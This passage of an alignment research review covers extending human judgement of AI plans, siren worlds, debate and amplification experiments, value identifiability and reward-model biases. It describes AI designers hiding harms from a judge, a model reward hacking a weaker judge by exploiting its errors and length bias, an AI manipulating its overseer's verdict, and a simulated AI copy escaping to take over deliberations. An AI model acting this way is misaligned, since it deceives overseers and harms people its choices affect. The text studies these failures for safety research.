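where $X_i$ describes the life of person $i$ and $f$ scores it. If she is choosing between actions $a$ and $b$, and only the third person's life depends on the choice, every other term is the same on both sides and cancels:

$$u(X^a) - u(X^b) = f(X_3^a) - f(X_3^b)$$

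Wentworth gives the example of a random person in Mumbai whose happiness he values. Almost nothing Wentworth does affects that happiness in a way he can predict, so he never has to think about it. For the same reason, nobody can infer from his choices how much he cares about it. He also doesn't need to estimate how good the whole world is, and never does.

The cancellation depends on utility being a sum, or close to one. If she also disliked inequality, the value of a gift to a friend would depend on how well off everyone else was, so the calculation would again include the stranger in Mumbai. For one small gift, though, a rough idea of everyone else's position would be enough.

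### A plan that affects a thousand people

Suppose the sum runs over 1,000 people. A gift to one of them changes one term, and the giver can judge that change well, especially if she knows the person. Now suppose all 1,000 live in one town, and an AI designs a new way to run the town's services. The plan changes every term, and the AI shows the person judging it how ten of the residents would fare.

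| | People | Change for each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the judge | 10 | +1 | +10 |
| Not shown | 990 | −0.1 | −99 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | −89 |

The judge sees a gain of 10 and approves the plan. She is right about the ten people, and nothing is wrong with her values. An alternative plan that raised all 1,000 terms by 0.1 would be worth +100, but she would see a gain of only 1 across the same ten residents and rank it far below the harmful plan.

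The AI doesn't have to intend any deception. The harm comes from trade-offs. Money, land and attention that go to the ten have to come from somewhere, so a designer whose score counts only those ten people gains by taking from the other 990, however wasteful the transfer. If a plan's effects on the 990 were unrelated to its effects on the ten, choosing plans by what they did for the ten would be inefficient but harmless, since the hidden effects would be those of a typical plan. A mediocre designer may never start taking from the others, because it is still finding improvements that harm nobody. A capable one uses those up and can then raise its score only at the expense of people the judge doesn't see, so the harder it searches, the more such plans it will show her.

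The judge could protect herself by choosing the ten people at random. About 90% of the time, all ten would be losers and she would turn the plan down. With a random sample of 100, the plan would look good only if the sample included all ten winners, and the chance of that is below one in ten billion. Random sampling works much less well when the harm is concentrated. If 999 people gain 0.1 each and one person loses 1,000, the true change is about −900, but a random sample of 100 will miss the one who loses nine times out of ten. The judge also needs to know what to sample. A list of residents, for example, leaves out people not yet born.

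Having her rank actions instead of outcomes doesn't help much either, because Wentworth's objections to that idea all apply here: she can't work through 1,000 households in her head, her model of the town may be wrong, and the plan may not fit into that model at all. Lazy evaluation adds another difficulty, because the wording of a proposal affects which parts of her model she expands. If the description never mentions the 990, she has no reason to compute anything about them.

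### Siren worlds and describable flaws

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, described an extreme case of this kind of failure. He imagined a malicious AI so confined that it can only propose future worlds, with an honest account of how to bring each one about. Its makers inspect a proposal and decide whether to go ahead. The AI can do harm only through its choice of worlds, so it designs what Armstrong calls a *siren world*, which looks irresistible on inspection but hides enormous suffering at a level of complexity that no inspector will reach. Such a world might seem odd and slightly frightening at first, but looking deeper would settle each of the inspector's doubts, until she felt that she was learning what she had valued all along.

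Siren worlds can be a problem even without a malicious AI. If they are possible, a thorough enough search for worlds that pass inspection will find them, whoever runs the search. Armstrong argues that this is so even if good worlds are more common among those that pass, as they should be, since a siren world needs extra machinery to hide its misery. The search returns the world that passes *best*, not a typical one, and a good world is unlikely to pass best. Happy people don't constantly announce that they are happy in case someone is watching, whereas puppets could. Armstrong calls the worlds that such a search selects *marketing worlds*. They may be terrible even if they aren't hiding anything in particular. Extra checks, such as a summary or an automated test, only add to the list of things that the selected world has to pass.

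Armstrong expects both the quality of the best candidates and the risk of a siren world to rise as the search widens, and he recommends searching less hard. His argument doesn't include an estimate of how thorough a search has to be before it becomes dangerous.

There may be another solution if every terrible world has a flaw that someone can put into words. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) considered whether a world could be very bad by human standards without anyone ever being able to explain why to a human. At first this seems possible, because people can take in only a finite number of descriptions, and even fewer if their values have to stay the same throughout. A powerful AI could therefore make the bad parts too complicated for any of those descriptions to capture.

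Armstrong then supposes that a second AI, powerful and trustworthy, helps people understand the world in question. He thinks it could always give them at least a summary of the flaw. Human values are vague and changeable, so anyone who calls a world terrible must have in mind some procedure for deciding what people value. They might pick out the values that stay constant, or work out what people would come to value later. The AI could name the value that the world violates and point to the step in the procedure that produced that value. If even this were impossible, Armstrong finds it hard to see how the world could be violating *human* values.

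I find this convincing as far as it goes, but the summary it guarantees may contain very little detail. It might be only "you would object to this if you thought about it for a century". A person who rejected a world for that reason would be relying almost entirely on her trust in the AI, and Armstrong is very sceptical that anyone will build an AI that deserves such trust. A fuller description might change the person's values, and Armstrong asks whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture without that happening. He adds that in many areas people have no settled values until someone presents the problem, and that the values they then form often depend on the phrasing. A reader raised the opposite worry, that people can know a work of art is bad without being able to say why.

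Demski argues in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* that if every bad proposal has a flaw that would lead a person to reject it once she heard about the flaw, a systematic search for objections is a good way to extend her judgement. The flaw in the town plan, that 990 people end up slightly worse off, takes one sentence to state. But somebody has to find the flaw, and the judge needs some reason to believe it is real.

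### Four proposals for extending human judgement

Demski described the difficulty as a lack of processing power, which prevents people from evaluating their values precisely. Wentworth, in a comment on Demski's post, thought this understated the problem because people probably never evaluate their values at all. They only compare actions, and only when the difference between the actions is fairly simple. Extending their judgement therefore means enabling them to compare actions that differ in more complicated ways, or whose differences depend on more complicated information. This is a smaller task than it first sounds, because the judge of the town plan needs only a reliable account of what changes between the options, rather than a score for 1,000 lives under each.

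According to Demski, a workable proposal needs both an abstract statement of what the fuller judgement is and a practical method for reaching it. He lists four candidates.

*Iterated amplification* defines a person's fuller judgement as the answer she would give if she could ask helpers, who could ask helpers of their own, and so on. The judge might ask ten helpers to look at 100 residents each, and each of those might ask ten more to look at ten residents each. Their reports would add up to −89. In practice, an AI would learn to give the answers such a hierarchy of people would give. This question suits the method because it divides neatly into parts. The question of whether a whole way of life is worth adopting may not divide this way, since a helper who sees a hundredth of it might find nothing wrong. Errors can also accumulate. This arrangement involves 111 people, including the judge,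 and if each of them has a 99% chance of getting their part right, the chance that they all do is only about 33%. That hardly matters for a sum, where small errors tend to cancel, but it matters a great deal for a chain of reasoning that fails if any one step does. Demski points out that if the imagined people reason about the AI in enough detail, its behaviour will influence their answers, and it may learn to manipulate the judgement it is supposed to follow.

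*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, defines the fuller judgement as whatever would win an ideal argument between two AI systems, with a human judge. If one debater presents the ten residents who gain, the other only has to mention the 990 who lose. Of the four proposals, the describable-flaw hypothesis supports this one most directly. Debate also assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It could fail if a false argument is too complicated for the judge to evaluate even with the other debater's help, or if the judge has a consistent bias that favours the wrong side.

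In *recursive reward modelling*, the fuller judgement is the utility function that people would specify with help from capable AI assistants. People align these assistants by the same process, with help from earlier assistants. An assistant could survey all 1,000 residents so that the judge scores the plan on its full effects. The process is vulnerable because each stage depends on the one before, so assistants that have learned to give pleasing reports will distort the scores used to train their successors. The process also produces a utility function for a powerful system to optimise, so Goodhart's law applies to any errors in that function.

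*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) moves furthest from the actual person. It defines people's values as what they would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew somewhat more and had grown up longer together. Such people would presumably ask about the other 990 residents without any prompting. But the definition includes no method for working out what they would think. No AI could simulate the ideal society, so it would have to reason about what that society would conclude, and nobody could check the result. People might also end up with different values depending on what they learned first, and the definition doesn't specify which version counts. Demski adds a case in which the ideal society simulates the real world, including an exact copy of the AI, to understand what it is deciding. If the copy could break out and take over the society's deliberations, it could make the resulting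 values as easy as possible to satisfy. Demski doesn't insist that anyone should worry about this particular case, but uses it to show that even an idealised judge can give an AI a reason to influence the verdict.

### Experiments on assisted judgement

Researchers have tested debate more than the other three in the past two years. Nearly all the tests use questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could score the judges. Such tests can show whether debate helps a judge learn the facts, such as what happens to the other 990 residents, but not whether she then weighs those facts as she would on reflection.

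Results with human judges are modestly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims about the disease. Each judge gave a first answer, then questioned either two AI debaters on opposite sides or a single AI adviser, which argued for the true answer only half the time. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued for a falsehood to someone whose first answer was right, and only 49% of those judges kept their answer. A persuasive one-sided presentation was enough to mislead the rest, without anything as elaborate as a siren world.

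Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate, but did not improve after they consulted a single adviser. The gain from debate looks larger than the one in the COVID-19 study, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. They finished with 53 correct answers from 92 people, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Pooling the judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Keeping only judgements made with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy to 75%, but left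 only 28% of the judgements.

So even with debate, about three judgements in ten were wrong in one study and four in ten in the other. These studies also put no optimisation pressure on the judge, since nobody trained the debaters to win. This pressure makes the town plan dangerous. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind added it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), although with an AI as the judge. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In the basic version, the stronger model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned reward by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

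With the critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up instead of declining. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than the two-point gain. On a task with no answer key, developers would not know when accuracy had peaked, so they could not stop training there.

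The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably produce this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its point. This complicates the describable-flaw hypothesis, because a flaw that takes 400 words to explain is describable in principle but can't be explained to this judge within those limits.

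An objection also helps only if the judge can use it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger AI debater with a weaker AI judge on programming and abstract-reasoning problems. In their baseline, a lone model defended its own answer, which made the comparison fairer than in the human studies, where the adviser defended an assigned one. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own after seeing the critique, summarising the objection instead of verifying it. Five pairings are too few to establish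 a rule, but the explanation is plausible. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique produced nearly all the improvement, and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

The evidence on replacing human judges with AI ones is mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, AI judges given human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, higher than the human judges.

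It is harder to say how much any of this would help against a far more capable system. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but the success rate fell in all four games as that system grew stronger. A stronger system is also better at searching, so it is more likely to come across a siren world.

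## Why choices and feedback fit many different values

Debate and similar methods help a person judge a plan she is shown. An AI that acts on her behalf also needs to know what she would want in cases she never sees. The usual evidence is her behaviour, meaning what she chooses and which outputs she rates higher. A quantity is *identifiable* from data if enough of it would single out the quantity's true value. Demski noted in his list of component problems that human values are not identifiable from behaviour alone. They are *underdetermined*, meaning that several sets of values fit the evidence equally well.

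### A perfectly rational agent

Someone's choices can fit many different values even if they never make a mistake. Suppose a woman's utility is $u = aX + bY$, where $X$ is her sister's happiness and $Y$ is the happiness of a stranger she will never meet. Nothing she does affects $Y$, so $bY$ is the same whichever option she picks. If phoning her sister raises $X$, she phones whenever $a$ is positive. She would behave the same way whether she wished the stranger well ($b = 1$), didn't care ($b = 0$) or wanted the stranger to suffer ($b = -1$), so an AI could not learn $b$ by watching her, however long it watched.

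An AI with the wrong $b$ does no harm as long as it can't affect $Y$ either. But it might find a way to raise $X$ by 1 that also lowers $Y$ by 50. This is a gain of 1 if $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, but a loss of 49 if both are 1, and the AI can't tell from her past behaviour which pair is right.

Wentworth adds in *The Pointers Problem* that behaviour depends only on an agent's estimates. For example, a man might be willing to pay up to £60 to treat a sick dog that would not otherwise recover. He might value the dog's recovery at £100 and think the treatment has a 60% chance of working, or value it at £600 and think the chance is 10%. If the treatment is useless, his purchases also don't show what he would want if he knew. He may care only about the dog's health, or he may care about doing everything a good owner does. If he learned the truth, his next choice would help settle this, but people never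 discover many of their mistakes.

Some theorems in decision theory seem to contradict this, because they recover a unique utility function from an agent's choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did so using gambles. Their method gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. If the agent's preferences are consistent, the resulting scale is unique except for its zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

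This method would recover $b$ if somebody offered the woman gambles on the stranger's happiness and saw how much of her sister's happiness she would give up to improve the odds. But she never faces a choice that affects $Y$, as these would. She could say hypothetically what she would choose, but Armstrong's worry about phrasing would apply to her answers.

Leonard Savage's theorem recovers an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities, which would settle the case of the dog. But it requires the agent's preferences among all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states of the world. With ten states and ten outcomes there are ten billion such assignments, and many make no sense, such as one that provides a sunny walk home only if it is raining. Demski concludes in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* that the decisions an agent actually makes are far from enough to determine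 its utility function.

### Rewards that nobody perceives

Even if designers gave an AI the right $b$, the AI would still have to find out how the stranger was doing. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies when an agent can learn to pursue something it does not perceive. Its example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, but will probably never see the result.

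Kosoy first shows that such a problem can be impossible to learn. An agent has two levers. One puts the world in a good state, worth 1, and the other puts it in a bad state, worth 0. The agent knows these values but not which lever is which, and it sees the same thing whichever lever it pulls. However long it tries, it never finds out, so it can expect only ½ per step, while an agent that knew the levers would get 1. It fails because the good and bad states look the same to it, even though it knows what each is worth and none of its actions are irreversible.

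Kosoy therefore restricts attention to rewards that depend on what the agent could observe if it looked. Two states count as different only if some course of action would produce observations with different probabilities in each. She proved that for every reward of this kind, under a continuity condition, the agent can run some experiment that estimates the reward correctly on average. Running the experiment may reduce the reward. In one illustration, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to check on them ruins them, so the agent has to look only occasionally. In a simplified setting, Kosoy also proved that an agent can learn to do nearly as well as one that knew its environment from the start, if it cares enough about the distant future and cannot make irreversible mistakes.

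By this test, an AI can in principle pursue the happiness of strangers, because someone could check on them, but it can't learn to pursue the happiness of ghosts whose condition makes no difference to anything observable. The test also excludes some values that seem sensible. A bodyguard robot may have good reason to step in front of a bullet, but it will make no observations afterwards, so Kosoy's basic framework cannot distinguish a death that saved someone from one that did not.

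Later work has treated unseen rewards as a practical problem for reinforcement learning. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, dropped the usual assumption that the agent always observes its reward. Many algorithms explore optimistically, trying actions of unknown value as though they were good. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, point out that this can lead to poor behaviour when some rewards are unobservable. An agent that never sees the reward for an action cannot correct its optimism about that action.

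### What different kinds of data leave open

An AI need not identify a person's values exactly if the remaining candidates would all lead it to do the same thing. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out when this is so. In their setting, a *reward function* $R$ scores each step from one state to the next, and an agent tries to maximise the total, with later rewards counting for less. Let $f(R)$ be the data that $R$ would produce in unlimited quantity, and $g(R)$ whatever the designers want to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The data are good enough for that use if

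$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In words, any two reward functions that the data can't separate must give the same answer.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour | The same, plus the scale, and in some environments more |
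| Choices between gambles over whole histories | The scale, *shaping*, and rewards for steps the agent cannot reach |
| Behaviour of an expert who makes random errors | Shaping, *redistribution*, and rewards for steps the agent cannot reach |
| Behaviour of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the expert goes |

*Shaping* gives each state an arbitrary bonus, which the agent gains on entering and loses on leaving. These gains and losses cancel over a whole history, apart from a term for the starting state, so they never change which policy is best. *Redistribution* changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same.

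Noisy comparisons can narrow down a person's values more than error-free ones if, as Skalse and colleagues assume, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Under their formula, someone who picks the better option 73% of the time values it one unit more than the other, and someone who picks it 88% of the time values it two units more. Error-free comparisons give only the order of the options. An AI that knows only that a person prefers A to B and B to C can't tell whether she would rather have B than a coin flip between A and C. She would if the values are 10, 9 and 0, but not if they are 10, 1 and 0. Noisy data helps with this only through the error rates, so its advantage depends on the errors following the assumed formula very closely.

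Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the designers only want the best policy for the environment in which the AI learned. Of the sources in the table, only error-free comparisons can fail to identify that policy, for the reason just given. Changing the environment makes the problem much worse. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and each is really worth 1. An AI that learned from an expert's behaviour might conclude that A is worth 101 and B is worth −99. Both reward functions give the action an average of 1, so they predict the same behaviour. Now suppose that in the new environment the action leads to B 90% of the time. The action is still worth 1, but the AI values it at −79. Skalse and colleagues proved that redistributing reward between outcomes in this way can give an action any value in the new environment, wherever the probabilities of its results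 have changed.

Comparisons avoid this failure, since the person comparing sees which outcome occurred. But they don't limit the reward for a step that was impossible during learning, and a capable AI may make such steps possible. Observing people in several environments helps more than combining different kinds of data from one environment, because most kinds leave similar ambiguities about the reward.

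### People who make mistakes

All these results assume that the AI knows how a person's values lead to her choices, including what kind of errors she makes. People make systematic errors, and nobody has a complete account of them. An AI that watches people therefore has to infer their values and their errors together.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and bad habits. The AI knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, so it can predict what she will do in any situation. It then looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Three explanations always fit:

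| Planner | Reward | Account of the person | What an AI would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R$ | She is good at getting what she wants | Help her get it |
| Anti-rational | $-R$ | She wants the opposite and is as bad as possible at getting it | Work against everything she pursues |
| Indifferent | $0$ | She wants nothing and just behaves this way | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |

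The anti-rational planner treats any reward function as if it had the opposite sign, so it does with $-R$ what the rational planner does with $R$. The indifferent planner ignores its input and always returns the person's policy $\pi$. *Any* reward function fits *any* behaviour, because there is always a planner that turns the first into the second. Even the rational planner can produce any behaviour, given the right reward function. Let $R_\pi$ give 1 point for doing whatever the person would do and 0 for anything else. Under $R_\pi$, she counts as perfectly rational, and all her mistakes count as things she wanted.

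Observing her in more environments cannot help the AI, because it already knows what she would do in all of them. Acting cautiously cannot protect it either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that for any policy the AI follows, its losses under some reward function are at least half the worst possible.

The obvious response is that an anti-rational person is a ridiculous hypothesis, and that the AI should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose someone has written a program for the intended pair, the one that people would consider a reasonable account of her values and biases. Running that planner on that reward gives $\pi$. One more short instruction, "ignore the reward and follow this policy", turns the result into the indifferent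 pair. Therefore

$$K(\text{indifferent}, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant that depends on the programming language. The same reasoning applies to $R_\pi$, and reversing both signs also takes only a short instruction:

$$|K(-p, -R) - K(p, R)| \le c$$

Counting running time as part of complexity does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does not help much either, because two bad explanations can be combined, with one applying in some situations and the other in the rest.

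These proofs show that the bad pairs are never much more complex than the intended one, but not that they are simpler. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a bad pair 20 bits more complex than the intended one would be about a million times less likely. But the proofs don't establish which pair is more complex, and changing the programming language could reverse a difference that small.

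Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity actively favours the bad pairs depends on the intended pair being considerably more complex. They present this as a conjecture and give three kinds of evidence. First, a reasonable account of human bias needs a lot of numerical detail, for example to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, people disagree about which choices are rational, and one person's view can change with the order of the questions. Third, thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for inferring people's values from their behaviour.

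This evidence shows only that the intended pair is complex. The conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, which may also be enormous. If the brain did contain a reward and a planner, the shortest program for its behaviour might compute both, and the bad pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one. A similar construction is possible in physics, but few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless there. A "law of nature" that lists every event fits history as well as the real laws do, and in principle it need not be much longer, since it could use the real laws to generate the list.

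The two cases still differ in an important way, because nothing guarantees that a brain divides neatly into a planner and a reward. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes between ascribing preferences to people in order to predict their behaviour and doing so in order to satisfy those preferences. An AI can predict people perfectly without separating a planner from a reward, so the theorem doesn't imply that human behaviour is hard to predict. It also doesn't rule out an AI learning human values, but it implies that behaviour and a general preference for simplicity are not enough without some further assumption about people.

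### Shared assumptions and structured values

People judge what somebody wants from their behavior all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* because observation alone cannot supply them. Demski suggests that encoding the same assumptions in an AI could help it infer what people want.

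The shared assumptions seem to cover more than rational choice. *Inverse option generation* reports four studies in which people inferred others' values from the options that came to those others' minds. For example, a friend planning dinner for a vegetarian couple considers pizza, burritos and penne alfredo, then settles on a stir-fry. A listener may infer that the friend loves penne alfredo, even though the friend didn't choose it, because it isn't a common enough choice to come up otherwise. This inference depends on what the listener already assumes about how people think.

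Looking inside a mind does not remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Bob could beat her only with two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he probably will because he seems confident. In this hand the two desires are opposites, but either could explain her call. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it computes her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this check works only if the variable labelled "cards" represents cards, and establishing that is an instance of the pointers problem.

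An AI also needs normative assumptions to interpret behaviour that it has influenced. If it shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the product, it may conclude that they like the product. To conclude instead that it manipulated them, it has to assume that their values stayed the same while their behaviour changed.

People don't always make the same assumptions when they interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. An AI that learns to interpret people as other people do will therefore learn their disagreements too. That is still far better than being unable to tell $R$ from $-R$, which people hardly ever disagree about.

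de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, addresses the problem of the stranger more directly. He calls it the *value generalization problem*: people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour could ever reveal. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He didn't learn this from anything the cousin did about scorpions. He inferred it from other things that the cousin almost certainly values, such as health.

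Many values are instrumental in this way, so an AI could infer them from more basic ones. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake and each impact is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if she has never thought about vaccines before. An AI that records only a utility function can store the 15 but not the reason for it. It might conclude that Miriam enjoys being vaccinated, and it would have no basis for predicting that she would also welcome a pill that prevents flu.

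This does let the AI learn more from a small sample, especially about unprecedented disasters, where statistics about past behaviour are no use. It helps with $b$ too. If the woman phones her sister because she values people's happiness in general, the AI can infer that she values the stranger's. But she may instead care about her sister because they grew up together, in which case $b$ could be zero. Both explanations fit all her choices, so the AI now has the same problem with her reasons that it had with her values. It still needs prior knowledge about people to choose between them. The same is true when a man takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. De Font-Reaulx points out that the second explanation becomes more likely if the AI already knows that he hates anchovies.

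He also leaves open what an AI should do about values based on false beliefs. If someone values smoking only because they think it's harmless, the formula can show this, but not whether the AI should get them cigarettes.

### Preference data for language models

The reward models used to train language models learn mostly from comparisons, so one can ask how much these problems matter in practice. The standard approach is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

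$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

This formula also makes noisy comparisons very informative in the results of Skalse and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that pairwise data identify only differences in reward, so scores that were all 10 points higher would fit the data equally well. This does not matter when choosing between two answers, but it means that a single score does not show whether an answer is good.

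More realistic models introduce other ambiguities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets each answer have a spread of opinion as well as an average reward. If 84% of people prefer one answer, the average difference in reward might be 1 with a spread of 1, or 10 with a spread of 10, and comparisons alone can't show which. The ranking is the same either way, but a larger difference in reward outweighs more of the KL penalty, so the scale affects how far training moves the policy. The ambiguity disappears if people also judge individual answers against two fixed thresholds.

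The formula also wrongly assumes that people's errors are random. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, labels also reflect fatigue, the instructions people received and disagreements about values. Each label reduces a complicated judgement to one choice. If the better answers in a dataset tend to be longer and more polite, a reward model can learn to reward length or politeness, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns. Such a model fits the data but scores a short, blunt and correct answer too low.

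*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that something other than preference data fills these gaps. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, called the *base model*. The study compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, the open model families of Meta and Google. The researchers had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. In earlier work, two reward models from one developer had been trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to "Freedom".

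The difference was general. Among their ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five words about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom. The base models showed the same difference before any reward training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on different base models, using identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and was surprisingly durable.

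One-word answers to grand questions are probably rare in preference data, so this test covers cases where the data constrain the reward model least. It doesn't show that two such models would disagree much about ordinary answers, and the measured effect was medium-sized. But an AI that optimises a reward hard tends to move towards unusual outputs, where the data are also thin. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect on ordinary text, where reward models slightly favour the outputs of their own base model, even after accounting for the preference data they were trained on. Reward models can also reverse their preference between two answers after a change that preserves the meaning, a failure that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines formally.

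More data would probably fix some of these failures, because they come from finite datasets, whereas the proofs about planners and rewards apply even with unlimited data. But more comparisons would not help if the better answer were always the longer one. Developers would then have to add another kind of information. One method is to score each answer on a written list of desirable properties, which *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes as an attempt to make the reward less underspecified. Another is to compare datasets that differ in irrelevant ways. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a model can then recover the features that matter, up to a relabelling, if only the irrelevant features vary in how they occur across datasets. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and somebody has to judge whether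 it holds. Length, for example, matters to a reader who asked for a short answer but may be irrelevant to one who wants a correct proof.

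## When the AI's model of the world lacks our concepts

Suppose somebody solved the identification problem, and an AI had a complete and correct record of what a person values. The record would be in her terms, and might list her sister's freedom from depression and the contentment of her ancestors' ghosts. An AI that predicts the world with other concepts may have no variable for either depression or ghosts, so it can't apply her utility function to its own model.

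Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this kind of situation an *ontological crisis*. In his version, a single agent replaces its own ontology. For example, programmers give an AI the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The AI then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Wentworth's dilemma about which world-model to use has the same structure, except that the old ontology belongs to a person and the new one to an AI.

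Programmers could avoid such crises by defining the AI's goal in terms of sense data, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about changes in the world, and any signal the AI receives is only a proxy for those changes.

### Mapping new states onto old ones

De Blanc's procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation. In the old model, the table $T_0^x$ gives the probabilities of what action $x$ does in each state, and the table $A_0$ gives the probabilities of what the agent observes in each state. $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ are the same tables in the new model. The agent has a utility function $U_0$ for the old states and needs one for the new states.

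The procedure looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so $\phi(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the new state $s$ corresponds to the old state $r$. The new utility function is then an average of the old one:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\, U_0(r)$$

To find a good $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones and asks how well each model can stand in for the other. One can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, applying the action there, and translating back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about observations. Using KL divergence to measure each mismatch, the procedure picks the maps with the smallest total:

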